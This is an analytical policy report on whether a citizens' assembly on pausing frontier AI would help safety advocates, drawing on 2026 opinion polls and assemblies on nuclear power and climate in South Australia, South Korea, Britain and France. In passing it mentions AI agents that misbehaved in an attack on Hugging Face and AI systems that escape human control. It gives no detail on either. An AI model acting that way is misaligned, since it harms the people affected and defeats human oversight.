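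| AP-NORC, 24–28 Sept. 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 Oct. 2026 | 1,381 voters | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, after Amodei's essay, yet support for stopping was two and a half times as high in Quinnipiac's poll. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and specified that companies would stop only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS gave no reason or end point for stopping. The pollsters' methods may explain part of the gap, but the wording probably explains much of it, since people seem much more willing to support a pause for safety evaluation than a permanent stop.

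The AI Policy Institute's two questions are even more useful for predicting an assembly, because the same people answered both. The ban in both questions would last until research proved more powerful systems safe. Support for it fell from 63 per cent when the only alternative was no regulation to 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The institute concludes that voters were rejecting a lack of regulation more than asking for a ban, and the results support that conclusion. An assembly that considered testing, audits and licensing would give its members many alternatives to a ban.

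However, the standards that beat the ban were demanding. They required companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they show that they can control it. If no company could show this, the rule would amount to a pause on smarter-than-human AI. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate support, because some people agree with most things, but 82 per cent is well above half.

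The sponsor of a poll can influence its wording. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, asked in its poll about a pause that would last until AI was "proven to be safe", wording that few people would argue against. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that a poll for the *Wall Street Journal* found 63 per cent support for pausing both AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Respondents who mainly dislike data centres could have said yes.

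Other surveys covered regulation in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in June and July 2026, 68 per cent of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent thought it had done too much. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that 48 per cent wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27 per cent somewhat more. In the same survey, 45 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race, though only 18 per cent were very concerned. This level of concern makes an American assembly less likely to dismiss extinction risk outright, but it is weak evidence of whether members would accept the drawbacks of a pause.

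The best evidence from outside the United States is the survey experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The gap was largest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China, respondents also chose safety-first proposals more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents were choosing rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not for training frontier models.

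In the same study, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and people in China preferred national rules. This result is less welcome for supporters of an international pause, because an agreement to stop would depend most on the United States and China.

### What several days of evidence could change

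A poll respondent can support a pause in ten seconds without giving anything up. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public may judge different proposals. An assembly member would spend days hearing what people would give up under a pause, who else would have to join and how anyone would enforce it.

The most persuasive argument against a pause would probably be that it would delay new medicines. Of 13 areas that the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about, medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to do good than harm, by 57 to 16 per cent. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. A patient who told an assembly a similar story could change votes, and a safety advocate would have no equally concrete victim to point to.

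Members would also hear about competition from rival countries. The Belgian panel asked the EU to move quickly to stay competitive, and as far as the record shows, nobody weighed that against the risk of losing control of AI. American opinion on competition with China looks unsettled. When Annenberg asked how AI would affect it, 43 per cent expected a negative effect and 5 per cent a positive one, but 30 per cent were unsure, the highest share for any of the 13 areas in the survey, and undecided people are easier to persuade in either direction. A "negative" effect could mean that America would fall behind or that the rivalry would become more dangerous, and these lead to opposite conclusions about a pause.

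Opinions about AI can also change quickly without an assembly. In Annenberg's full samples, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent in the four months between its spring and summer 2026 surveys. Among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, the correlation between their first and second answers about AI's likely effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their relative position. This suggests that most people have a view, but that several days of evidence could shift it.

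Deliberation doesn't necessarily reduce support for a pause. Members who learned how the Hugging Face agents behaved might become more cautious, as the audience at Harvard did after hearing about extinction risk. But people who deliberate can refuse to stop a technology even after studying its risks in detail, as South Koreans did in 2017 when they voted to finish two nuclear reactors. Of the four proposals, an immediate national halt looks the most likely to fail, because it has the clearest drawbacks and the weakest response to the concern about rivals. Limits on pace look the most likely to pass. A conditional pause could pass or fail, depending on how well its supporters define the danger sign that would trigger it.

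The assembly's size and voting rule add to the uncertainty. If 55 per cent of the public wanted companies to slow down or stop, as in the CBS poll, a random group of 40 people would lack a majority for that view nearly a third of the time, even if nobody changed their mind. Balancing the group by political party would make this less likely, since 68 per cent of Democrats but only 41 per cent of Republicans held that view. The 77 per cent support for stopping or slowing in Quinnipiac's poll would meet a 75 per cent threshold but not Snohomish County's 80 per cent threshold.

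The form of the ballot could matter just as much. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. If an assembly with those views voted yes or no on a halt alone, the result would depend on how many of the 47 per cent preferred a halt to the current pace, which Quinnipiac did not ask. If members ranked all the options instead, the published result could show a majority for slowing down even if the halt failed.

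## Sponsors and campaigners whose assemblies went against them

Assemblies on nuclear power and climate change have already disappointed the people who called for them. These cases help test the middle steps of the argument: that an unwelcome verdict harms the losing side, that opponents cite it, and that citing it does more harm when the losing side sponsored the assembly. In South Australia and South Korea, the assemblies voted against their sponsors' positions. In Britain, campaigners got an assembly that could not consider their main demand. In France, an assembly backed ambitious measures that the government then weakened.

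### A premier's jury on nuclear waste

In 2015 the government of South Australia set up a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, on whether the state should expand its nuclear industry. The commission's most contentious recommendation, in its May 2016 report, was that the state should store other countries' high-level nuclear waste for a fee, which it estimated would earn 100 billion dollars more than it cost. Jay Weatherill, the Labor premier, was open to the idea but wanted public consent. In his official response, he called the consultation that followed the biggest in the state's history (Parliament of South Australia, *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission*, 2016). Staff visited 120 places, and more than 50,000 people took part.

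The programme began with a jury of about 50 residents, who chose the topics for the whole state to discuss. A much larger jury at the end met for six days over three weekends and heard more than 100 witnesses. It was asked under what circumstances, if any, the state could take foreign waste. News reports gave its size as 350, but Carson counts 328 members in *Learnings from South Australia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*. Carson was research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which designed the process.

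On 6 November 2016 the jury reported that two thirds of its 328 members, or about 219 people, did not want to pursue the plan under any circumstances. *Loud and Clear*, a document by campaigners against the plan, put the figure higher, at 70 per cent of 350, or 245 people.

A survey of 4,000 South Australians had found 43 per cent in favour of pursuing the plan and 37 per cent against. Even if every undecided person had turned against it, opposition would have reached only 57 per cent. The jury's question also invited a yes with conditions. So either some supporters changed their minds during the six days, or the jury had a higher proportion of opponents than the state did.

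Supporters of the plan preferred the second explanation. Haydon Manning, a political scientist who had appeared as an expert witness, wanted the state to keep investigating the plan. In *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury* (2016), he argued that people who loathe nuclear power are more willing to give up three weekends than people who are indifferent to it. Carson replies that only about 5 per cent of jurors held strong views, roughly what would be expected in the wider population. But the organisers had not matched the jury to the population on attitudes to nuclear waste, so they could not rule out a milder bias.

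Manning had better evidence for his complaint about the witnesses. Jurors chose them by each placing five stickers beside names on a list of about 200, 40 of which had no biographical notes. By Manning's count, economists who opposed the plan spoke for more than 100 minutes in one day, while Mike Young, who had chaired the committee that advised on the commission's economic modelling, spoke for 12. The official advisory board also criticised the jury's size and its choice of witnesses, according to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016). Carson adds that a faction of jurors wore red dots on their name tags to mean "no", and that the foundation noted about 30 comments from people who felt intimidated.

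These flaws could have changed votes, but they are less likely to have changed the result, because much of the opposition was about trust. In his own summary, Weatherill said that jurors doubted the commission's financial modelling and the government's ability to build and run such a facility. They also gave great weight to the distrust felt by Aboriginal South Australians, on whose land Britain had tested nuclear weapons in the 1950s. More time for Young might have answered the doubts about the modelling, but an economist could do little about jurors' doubts about the government or the distrust among Aboriginal South Australians.

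The verdict damaged the plan within five days. Steven Marshall, the leader of the opposition Liberals, had consistently derided the jury but now cited its verdict. InDaily's *DUMPED* (2016) reports that he withdrew his party's support for any further investigation and said the jury had sounded the plan's "death knell". He added that Weatherill, who had "placed a lot of store" in the process, had been "absolutely smacked in the face". This is good evidence for step 4 of the argument, because Marshall used the premier's sponsorship against him without needing to respect citizens' juries.

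Nigel McBride, head of the business group Business SA and a prominent supporter of the plan, agreed that it was dead. He blamed Weatherill for giving a jury an issue "far too complex" for one.

On 15 November, Weatherill tried to limit the damage by contrasting the jury's verdict with the survey of 4,000 people and saying that only a referendum could now settle the matter. But he promised no change in policy or law. By June 2017 he was calling the plan dead and had ruled out reviving it if he won the next election, as InDaily's *There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this* reports. Nobody appears to have revived it since. Even so, the state's Liberals later supported building nuclear power stations and backed away only after an election defeat, according to RenewEconomy's *S.A. Liberals who first pushed 100 pct renewables then went nuclear*.

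It is hard to say how much of this the jury caused. The royal commission had said that the plan needed support from both main parties, and in 2017 Weatherill blamed the lack of that support. Marshall faced an election in 2018 and might have turned against the plan anyway. The jury at least gave him a respectable reason to do so and made him appear to be following the public.

The winners attacked the process too. In *South Australian Citizens’ Jury Rejects International Nuclear Waste Dump Plan*, the Friends of the Earth campaigner Jim Green praises the verdict but calls the jury part of an attempt to manufacture support for the dump. Iain Walker of newDemocracy thought people who had said the process was fixed should "eat their words". A safety group that funded an assembly could expect the same suspicion from its opponents beforehand, even if the assembly then decided against it.

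### A president's poll on two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power, which supplied about a third of the country's electricity. He then suspended work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, reports that they were 28.8 per cent complete and had cost 1.4 billion dollars. After an outcry over the money and local jobs, Moon put the decision to a deliberative poll and said he would respect the result.

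The organisers surveyed 20,000 people and drew 500 from the 5,981 who were interested in taking part. They balanced the group on age, gender and attitudes to the two reactors, which the South Australian organisers had not done. Each side wrote a chapter of the briefing book, and each chapter came first in half the copies. Members also watched video lectures from both sides. In October 2017 they met for a three-day forum, where the two sides answered their questions and rebutted each other.

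Of the 471 people who completed the process, 59.5 per cent voted to finish the reactors and 40.5 per cent to abandon them. But 53.2 per cent wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run, against 35.5 per cent who wanted to keep relying on it.

The two majorities need not have consisted of the same people. With 59.5 per cent of members in favour of finishing the reactors and 53.2 per cent in favour of using less nuclear power, at least 12.7 per cent must have wanted both. The overlap was close to that minimum if everyone who voted to abandon the reactors also wanted less nuclear power, which seems likely. About one member in eight would then have decided both questions by siding with the supporters of nuclear power on the first and its opponents on the second.

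Moon accepted the verdict two days after the organisers announced it. *South Korean president accepts public decision* (World Nuclear News) reports that he asked people who had supported his election pledge to respect the result too. He also kept his policy of building no new reactors after these two. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) judged that the decision, though it looked like a direct blow to the phase-out, had given the phase-out some legitimacy at home. The losing side therefore failed to stop the two reactors but kept its wider policy for the rest of Moon's term. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned the phase-out after winning the 2022 election, but the panel is unlikely to have caused this, since it had voted for less nuclear power.

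People outside the country could easily have missed the second result. On the day of the announcement, the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body, published *South Korean public gives strong support for construction of new reactors* (2017). The title is defensible as a description of the first vote, but misleading about what the members thought of nuclear power.

Critics from both camps found fault with the poll. Some commentators thought that Moon had pressured members to vote against the reactors by stopping construction before they met, but any such pressure failed. From the other side, The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* argues that a party which wins an election on a pledge should carry it out. That argument matters for AI because Moon already had the power and an electoral mandate to cancel the reactors, and he lost both by holding the poll.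 This case is the closest of the four to step 2, in which an assembly takes away something that its sponsor would otherwise have kept. However, the outcry had begun before the poll, and Moon might have retreated even without the poll.

Safety advocates would be taking a similar gamble if they asked for an assembly on a testing law that a government had already promised.

### A climate assembly that could not discuss the date

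Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement, brought parts of London to a standstill in April 2019. It wanted Britain to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025, and its third demand was that the government create a citizens' assembly and be led by its decisions. On 18 June 2019 Gail Bradbrook, speaking for the movement at a hearing of MPs, proposed the 2025 target and asked for an assembly "to look at how feasible that is" (House of Commons transcript, *Clean Growth Strategy and International Climate Change Targets*, 2019).

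The request was risky because an assembly with this remit could have studied the evidence and concluded that the 2025 date was impossible to meet. Ministers would then have quoted that conclusion for years.

Two days later six committees of MPs announced plans for a different assembly. The Week's *Citizens’ assembly to tackle climate emergency* presented it as a concession to Extinction Rebellion. But Climate Assembly UK explains in its report that government and Parliament had written a 2050 target into law that same month. Members had to recommend how to meet that target and could not say that it was 25 years too late.

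van de Geer (2020), in *The Citizens’ Assembly on climate change is starting with one hand tied*, described plans for 110 members, matched to the population on attitudes to climate change as well as on age, education and region. They began work in Birmingham on 24 January 2020. Two days earlier the movement had published its position in Extinction Rebellion UK's *Extinction Rebellion welcomes Climate Assembly UK but mourns its lack of urgency* (2020). It complained that the government could ignore the assembly completely and that the 2050 target "hamstrung" it. It also supported the deliberation itself, promised not to interfere, and called the assembly a small step in the right direction.

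The assembly members made more than 50 key recommendations on reaching net zero by 2050 and also suggested ways to recover from the pandemic, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. They did not vote on a 2025 date. The House of Commons later invited them to a hearing on what had happened to their work. After the results were known, Extinction Rebellion UK's *Initial thoughts about Climate Assembly UK* still put the 2050 date at the top of its criticisms.

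Opponents of climate policy also attacked the assembly. The campaign group Net Zero Watch said it would be a "dangerous mistake" to treat the findings as a mandate, or even as a reflection of public opinion. One of its objections resembled Extinction Rebellion's. It quoted the assembly's own statement that members were to discuss how Britain should meet the target, not whether it should.

There is little sign that the assembly set back the campaign for 2025. Parliament had chosen 2050 before any members were selected, and the assembly never voted on the date, so opponents had no vote against 2025 to quote. It may have done less obvious harm by giving 2050 a plan with public backing and making 2025 look more eccentric. Nobody appears to have measured this.

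The assembly's narrow remit therefore prevented it from either rejecting or endorsing Extinction Rebellion's demands. An assembly on AI with a similar remit might be asked how Britain should carry out a testing law that Parliament had already passed, and it could then neither reject nor recommend a pause. Extinction Rebellion could also criticise the assembly more freely than Weatherill could criticise his, because it had championed assemblies in general but had not sponsored this one.

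### A welcome verdict that the government weakened

France gave its assembly far more time and a much bigger promise. The 150 members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat were asked to find measures that would cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice", according to CESE, the official advisory council that organised it. As in Britain, the sponsor had set the goal and left the means to the members. In January 2020 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without a filter" to a referendum or to Parliament, or to put them directly into regulations, according to an account of the main measures by a network of climate groups in CDURABLE.info's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020).

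The members delivered 149 proposals on 21 June 2020. The votes were often lopsided. Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* reports that 85 per cent supported a referendum on adding climate protection to the first article of the constitution, and 76 per cent wanted to change its preamble. The members also asked for a referendum on making ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature, a crime.

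The verdict was about as good as climate campaigners could have hoped for, but much of it was later weakened or dropped. Réseau Action Climat, the network of climate groups, listed measures missing from the government's finance bill, such as a cut in the sales tax on train tickets from 10 to 5.5 per cent. The assembly's members had also wanted tax allowances for driving to work to depend on a car's emissions, but the government offered only a special rate for electric cars. France never held the constitutional referendum.

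The government's changes did not all weaken the members' proposals. The members had proposed a carbon score on all consumer products and services. In February 2021 the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021), a comparison by its expert support group, noted that the government's climate bill had made this part of a wider environmental label. The experts thought the wider label had an advantage because it would not reduce emissions at the expense of other resources.

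Both sides of the debate over the climate bill cited the convention's proposals. When convention members appeared before the parliamentary committee on the bill, the chair introduced it as coming from their proposals, according to the Assemblée nationale record. Critics used the same proposals to argue that the bill fell short. A press collection compiled by Météo-France (2021) includes a *Le Monde* article about discord between the convention and the presidential palace, and a *La Croix* article headlined with the claim that a citizens' convention cannot replace the legislator. That claim is an objection to the process, and it was convenient for a government that wanted to filter the proposals after all.

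Macron's promise proved difficult to enforce. In May 2021, the MP Paula Forteza submitted a written question about it to the minister for ecological transition on behalf of a member of the public. The Assemblée nationale's *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (2021) shows that Forteza renewed the question in January 2022 and that it lapsed that June, when the parliamentary term ended.

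The convention's 149 published proposals gave campaigners a detailed list to compare with the bill, and they could show that ordinary people, not only environmental groups, had asked for each missing item. But safety advocates who hope that a favourable assembly would lead to a licensing law should expect a smaller gain than the verdict suggests.

### How closely these cases resemble AI

The four subjects differ from frontier AI and from one another in ways that could affect both the vote and what politicians do with it.

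| Case | How familiar was the subject? | What harm could members point to? | What had the authorities promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia | Uranium mining was familiar, a deep waste store was not | Past nuclear tests on Aboriginal land | To make the public's view central to the decision |
| South Korea | Very: the country had 24 reactors | The Fukushima disaster in nearby Japan in 2011 | To respect the result |
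| Britain | Fairly, and the target was already law | Some damage visible, the worst still to come | Nothing binding |
| France | Fairly | As in Britain | To pass proposals on "without a filter" |
| Assembly on frontier AI | Chatbots are familiar, systems that escape control are not | Incidents without casualties, such as the attack on Hugging Face | Depends on the sponsor, usually only a response |

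An assembly may vote against caution even after a visible disaster. The Korean members knew about Fukushima and rated safety as the most important consideration, at 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, ahead of the stability of the electricity supply (6.33) and the environment (6.29), but they still voted to finish the reactors. An assembly on AI could similarly put safety first and vote against a pause. These positions would be consistent, because its members might think that companies can make AI safe without stopping, as the Koreans presumably thought about reactors.

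The cautious side sometimes wins. Premier Weatherill asked people to accept a new risk, and the jury refused. Safety advocates would have more in common with the jurors who voted no than with Weatherill. Those jurors distrusted the institutions that wanted to take the risk, and Americans report little trust in AI companies and their leaders. An assembly asked whether a company should be allowed to build AI smarter than humans might react similarly.

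In Korea, the sponsor wanted caution. Members may have voted as they did in both cases because they preferred not to disturb what was already happening. South Australia had no foreign waste, and most jurors wanted to keep it that way. Korea had two reactors under construction, with 1.4 billion dollars already spent, and most members wanted to finish them. AI development looks more like the Korean case, because companies have already built data centres and hired staff. If this explanation is right, people would find it easier to refuse a new step, such as letting AI systems improve themselves without human direction, than to stop work already well under way. Two votes are weak evidence for a general rule, but safety advocates who help draft a ballot might consider this possibility.

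Whether these leaders followed the verdict may have depended on how much work it required. Moon only had to let the builders return, and Weatherill only had to do nothing. Macron would have needed dozens of laws, new money and a change to the constitution, each of which gave somebody a chance to object. The leaders' earlier promises explain less than one might expect, since Macron made the most sweeping promise and watered down the result, while Moon made a simpler one and kept it within days.

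If an assembly rejected a pause, its verdict could take full effect at once, because companies would carry on as before and no minister would have to act. If it supported one, somebody would have to write a law, find inspectors and negotiate with other countries, and the proposal might lose much of its content over the following years, as the French proposals did. This imbalance puts safety advocates at a disadvantage, but it is smaller for modest requests. For example, a government that already has a safety institute could give it more money fairly quickly.

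In *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, Shin and Lee (2021) compare two Korean exercises on nuclear energy policy and argue that deliberation works better when people expect the authorities to accept the outcome. Members have more reason to do the reading if they think their verdict will count. But a sponsor that motivates members by promising to accept the outcome will find it harder to reject a verdict it dislikes.

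### How often sponsors get what they want

These cases are famous partly because something went wrong. A newspaper has little reason to report that a council asked residents about a bus route and they supported the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 assemblies meet and 50 go against their sponsors. If half of those 50 become well known, but only 2 per cent of the other 950 do, people will have heard of more defeats (25) than successes (19), although only 5 per cent of the assemblies went against their sponsors.

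Nobody appears to have published a count of how often assemblies' verdicts match what their sponsors wanted. DemocracyNext's chart of mini-publics would be a natural place to start one. The academic literature on these nuclear cases consists mainly of close comparisons. Shin and Lee examined two exercises in one country, and *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021) compared public participation in nuclear energy in Taiwan and South Korea. Such studies can help explain a defeat, but they don't show how common defeats are. Research on which recommendations politicians adopt doesn't measure this either, because it starts after the verdict.

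Counting how often assemblies go against their sponsors would be hard to do well. Researchers would need a record of what each sponsor wanted before the assembly met, and many sponsors have no firm preference or would rather not reveal it. Researchers would also have to decide how to classify mixed results. Moon, for example, lost the vote on the reactors but won the one on long-term policy. Macron got the ambitious proposals he had said he wanted, but then seems to have wanted less ambitious ones.

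Even a reliable figure might not apply to a safety group, because governments can choose questions whose likely answers they can accept and decline to convene assemblies they expect to lose. Britain's committees, for example, did not ask whether 2050 was soon enough. If sponsors generally behave like this, they will win more often than a safety group that asks an open question about a pause. Carson presents the South Australian jury as proof that such processes are not a rubber stamp. That jury was not one, but a single defeat for a sponsor does not show how independent other assemblies are.

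The AI panels held so far cannot fill this gap in the evidence. None is known to have gone against its sponsor as Weatherill's jury did, but few of the sponsors had made a policy depend on the result.

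## How a verdict against extinction risk would be cited

Steven Marshall could turn the South Australian jury's verdict against Weatherill because everyone knew Weatherill had set up the jury. If a safety group's own assembly called extinction risk science fiction, opponents could turn that verdict against the group in the same way. The damage would depend on who quoted the verdict and whether politicians and voters took notice.

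### Why people believe a result its sponsor did not want

Suppose a safety group pays for an assembly on extinction risk. Before the assembly meets, observers see a 50 per cent chance that the public, after hearing the evidence, would share the group's view that the risk deserves serious attention. How much the verdict changes that estimate depends on how they think the group ran the process.

| | Chance of a favourable verdict if the informed public agrees with the group | Chance if it disagrees | Observers' belief after a favourable verdict | Belief after an unfavourable verdict |
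|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers trust the process | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Observers suspect bias | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The bottom row can be worked out from 100 hypothetical assemblies run by a group that observers suspect. The informed public agrees with the group in 50 of them. Of those 50 assemblies, 45 reach favourable verdicts, as do 30 of the other 50, so only 45 of the 75 favourable verdicts, or 60 per cent, reflect real agreement. The public agrees with the group in only five of the 25 assemblies that end unfavourably, so after an unfavourable verdict observers put the chance that the public agrees at 20 per cent.

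Suspicion of an assembly removes most of the benefit of winning but doesn't reduce the harm of losing. It also makes losing rarer, so the average effect on observers is still zero, because 75 gains of 10 points balance 25 losses of 30. But a suspect assembly's verdict could never persuade a legislator who would vote for a safety law only if at least 70 per cent sure that the public supported it.

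Suppose instead that a technology company paid for an assembly that dismissed extinction risk. Suspicious observers would go from 50 to 60 per cent confidence that the informed public agrees with the company. If a safety group had paid, the same dismissal would move them to 80 per cent. This is the best argument for step 4, that a citation is stronger if safety advocates were the sponsors. However, a dismissal from a neutral assembly that observers trusted would also move them to 80 per cent, so a safety group that refused to sponsor any assembly would still be exposed to a dismissal from a well-run one that someone else paid for.

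The example assumes that observers think the process was competent. If they think it was so chaotic that the verdict was little better than chance, they will learn almost nothing from either result, which is roughly what Manning wanted people to conclude about the South Australian jury. The verdict is also evidence about what informed people think, not about how dangerous AI is. Observers could lower their estimate to 20 per cent on the first question without changing their minds on the second.

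Opinion polls already show that a sponsor affects how easily a result can be discounted. Sceptics can easily discount a poll published by TechNet (2025), a trade group for technology companies, in which 55 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their lives. An opponent of a pause would do better to quote the AI Policy Institute, which supports stricter rules and whose own survey found that voters prefer required safeguards to a ban, because sceptics would find it harder to discount.

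### Who would want to quote a dismissal

Companies that oppose regulation would have the money to publicise a verdict against extinction risk. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign fund that can spend without limit, backed by technology executives and investors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that it had 31.5 million dollars left at the end of June, after transferring 20 million to affiliated groups. Its offshoot, Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It would cost little to write an advert that used the verdict of a safety group's own assembly against the group.

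Leading the Future might find an assembly's vote for a single federal standard more useful than a verdict against extinction risk. CNBC found that the group and its main rival both support some guardrails, and differ most over whether a single federal standard should override state laws. Leading the Future even pointed to its support for New York's AI law.

Officials who want faster AI development would have a simpler use for an assembly's dismissal of extinction risk. Vice President JD Vance argued in 2025 that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* quotes the speech alongside a comment by Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, who objected to a shift from evidence-based safety towards arguments based on speculation and existential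 risk. Kapoor might well quote an assembly that shared this objection. But he also warned that companies would take more risks if governments explicitly disavowed safety, so he would presumably use the assembly's verdict to argue for different safety rules, while Vance would presumably use it to argue for fewer rules.

### The argument over the 2023 summit

Campaigners in Britain had already demanded a public voice on AI while criticising the focus on frontier risk. On 30 October 2023, two days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and experts published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces much of it. The signatories complained that the summit was closed and "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems",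 and that the companies building those systems were trying to shape the rules. They wanted the communities most exposed to harm from AI to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

Others also contrasted speculative future risks with present harms. In *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Amnesty International objected to "speculative discourses" that came at the expense of people whose rights AI was already affecting. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, held a rival "People's Summit for AI Safety" and accused the official summit of looking years ahead while ignoring present damage. Despite its name, the rival event brought together experts, campaigners and creators, not people chosen by lottery.

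Sunak has already made a remark that would answer a verdict against extinction risk. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* quotes him saying that people need not lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised.

Connected by Data, which coordinated the letter with two other organisations, also convened the People's Panel on AI that week. Anyone could have presented the panel's seven recommendations as proof that the public agreed with the letter. But the members had made that harder by asking to hear more about AI as a weapon of mass destruction, so they evidently did not just absorb their convener's priorities.

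*Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a paper the AI Fringe published after its events, has separate chapters by industry, academics, civil society and the panel, several of which invoke the public. The industry chapter argues that existential risks "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence", and that the government should put people's concerns about present-day AI first so that it can keep promoting adoption, though it also asks for provisions on existential risk. The civil society chapter cites one of the panel's recommendations as evidence that the public wants regulation. The panel is more modest in its own chapter, warning that "no one group can speak for the entire public".

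That chapter also proposes judging government policy by whether AI delivers public good, rather than by the question "Did we prevent the worst harms?" This is the sentence that an opponent of frontier policy could most easily misuse. Connected by Data edited the chapter, so readers cannot tell whether the members or the organisers came up with this test.

There is little documented evidence that the criticism set back work on frontier safety. The government still announced an AI Safety Institute at the summit. In *After the Summit*, Hawes and Hall (2023) thought it reasonable to argue that present harms belonged at the centre of the agenda, but they saw no obvious sign that work on long-term risks had held back work on nearer ones. Some academic critics thought that existential risk received too much attention and wanted wide democratic participation, though they had never dismissed the possibility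 of AI "running amok". After the summit, they conceded in The Conversation that their worries about it had been "somewhat misplaced".

### Polls and panels quoted since 2025

Nobody appears to have quoted a mini-public on AI to argue against frontier safety policy yet. Opponents have had little to quote, since none of these groups has voted down a safety policy or dismissed extinction risk. Polls have come closer to being used this way. *Poll* (2026), a news story reposted on an anonymous blog, quotes a commentator named Ball on a survey of Trump and Harris voters: "They don't actually want to shut the whole thing down." The same survey found that 54 per cent of Trump voters outside the MAGA movement would put safe, well-regulated AI first even if China then developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, at 42 per cent each way.

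CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it". Amodei could quote the headline to support limits on the pace of development, and an opponent of a pause could quote only its last four words to argue against one.

Anyone who quoted 40 residents dismissing extinction risk would have to explain why national polls show widespread concern about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent support independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many say the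 same about protecting workers, compared with slightly less than half for competing with China. A dismissal could still be powerful, because its supporters would argue that the assembly had studied the evidence and poll respondents had not.

### What politicians and lobbyists do with an assembly

Politicians tend to act on the recommendations they already like. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed 571 proposals from 39 public participation exercises that Spanish municipalities ran between 2007 and 2011. The municipalities carried out 35 per cent in full, rejected just under a third, and changed or only partly carried out the rest.

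A proposal had a 46 per cent chance of full implementation if the governing politicians and the responsible civil servants both fully supported it, and a 17 per cent chance without that support. Proposals that challenged existing policy had a 26 per cent chance, compared with 42 per cent for those that did not, and expensive proposals were also less likely to be fully implemented. Municipalities carried out every proposal in full after four of the 39 exercises and none after three. After the other 32, they picked some proposals and left others.

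The proposals Font and colleagues studied were mostly modest local ones, such as a walking trail from a castle, and they came from participatory budgets and advisory councils as well as one-off workshops. The study also measured what municipalities did with proposals, not what politicians said about them. Still, a dismissal of extinction risk would have most of the features that helped proposals get adopted. It costs nothing and, in a country without frontier rules, it leaves existing policy alone. A minister who already disliked such rules would find it very convenient, though one who had spent a year on a testing law would probably look for a different recommendation from the assembly to cite.

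If that is right, a citation mostly gives politicians a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do. It could change the outcome only where enough of them were undecided, for instance in a close vote on a bill. Election campaigns might make selective quotation worse. Saintraint and Suiter (2024), who studied Irish politicians' motives for using assemblies, note that candidates can gain by highlighting differences and avoiding common ground. Candidates therefore have little reason to quote 19 proposals that everybody supports.

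Lobbyists can also try to discredit an assembly before it reports. *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups* (Hendriks 2002) describes a citizens' jury in New South Wales on whether drinks containers should carry a refundable deposit. Beverage and packaging companies, which opposed deposits, called the jury biased, said their own market surveys made it pointless, and unsuccessfully lobbied the premier and the environment minister. They withdrew a week before the jury met.

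After they withdrew, the organisers had to exclude the environmental groups too, because jurors would otherwise have heard only one side. Officials and academics presented the arguments instead, and jurors were frustrated that they could not question the groups themselves. Hendriks writes as an insider, having managed the social research for the government review behind the jury. The tactic would work just as well against an assembly on AI. If the leading AI companies refused to send speakers, a fair-minded convener might feel obliged to drop the safety groups, and the members would not hear from the people most likely to explain frontier risk.

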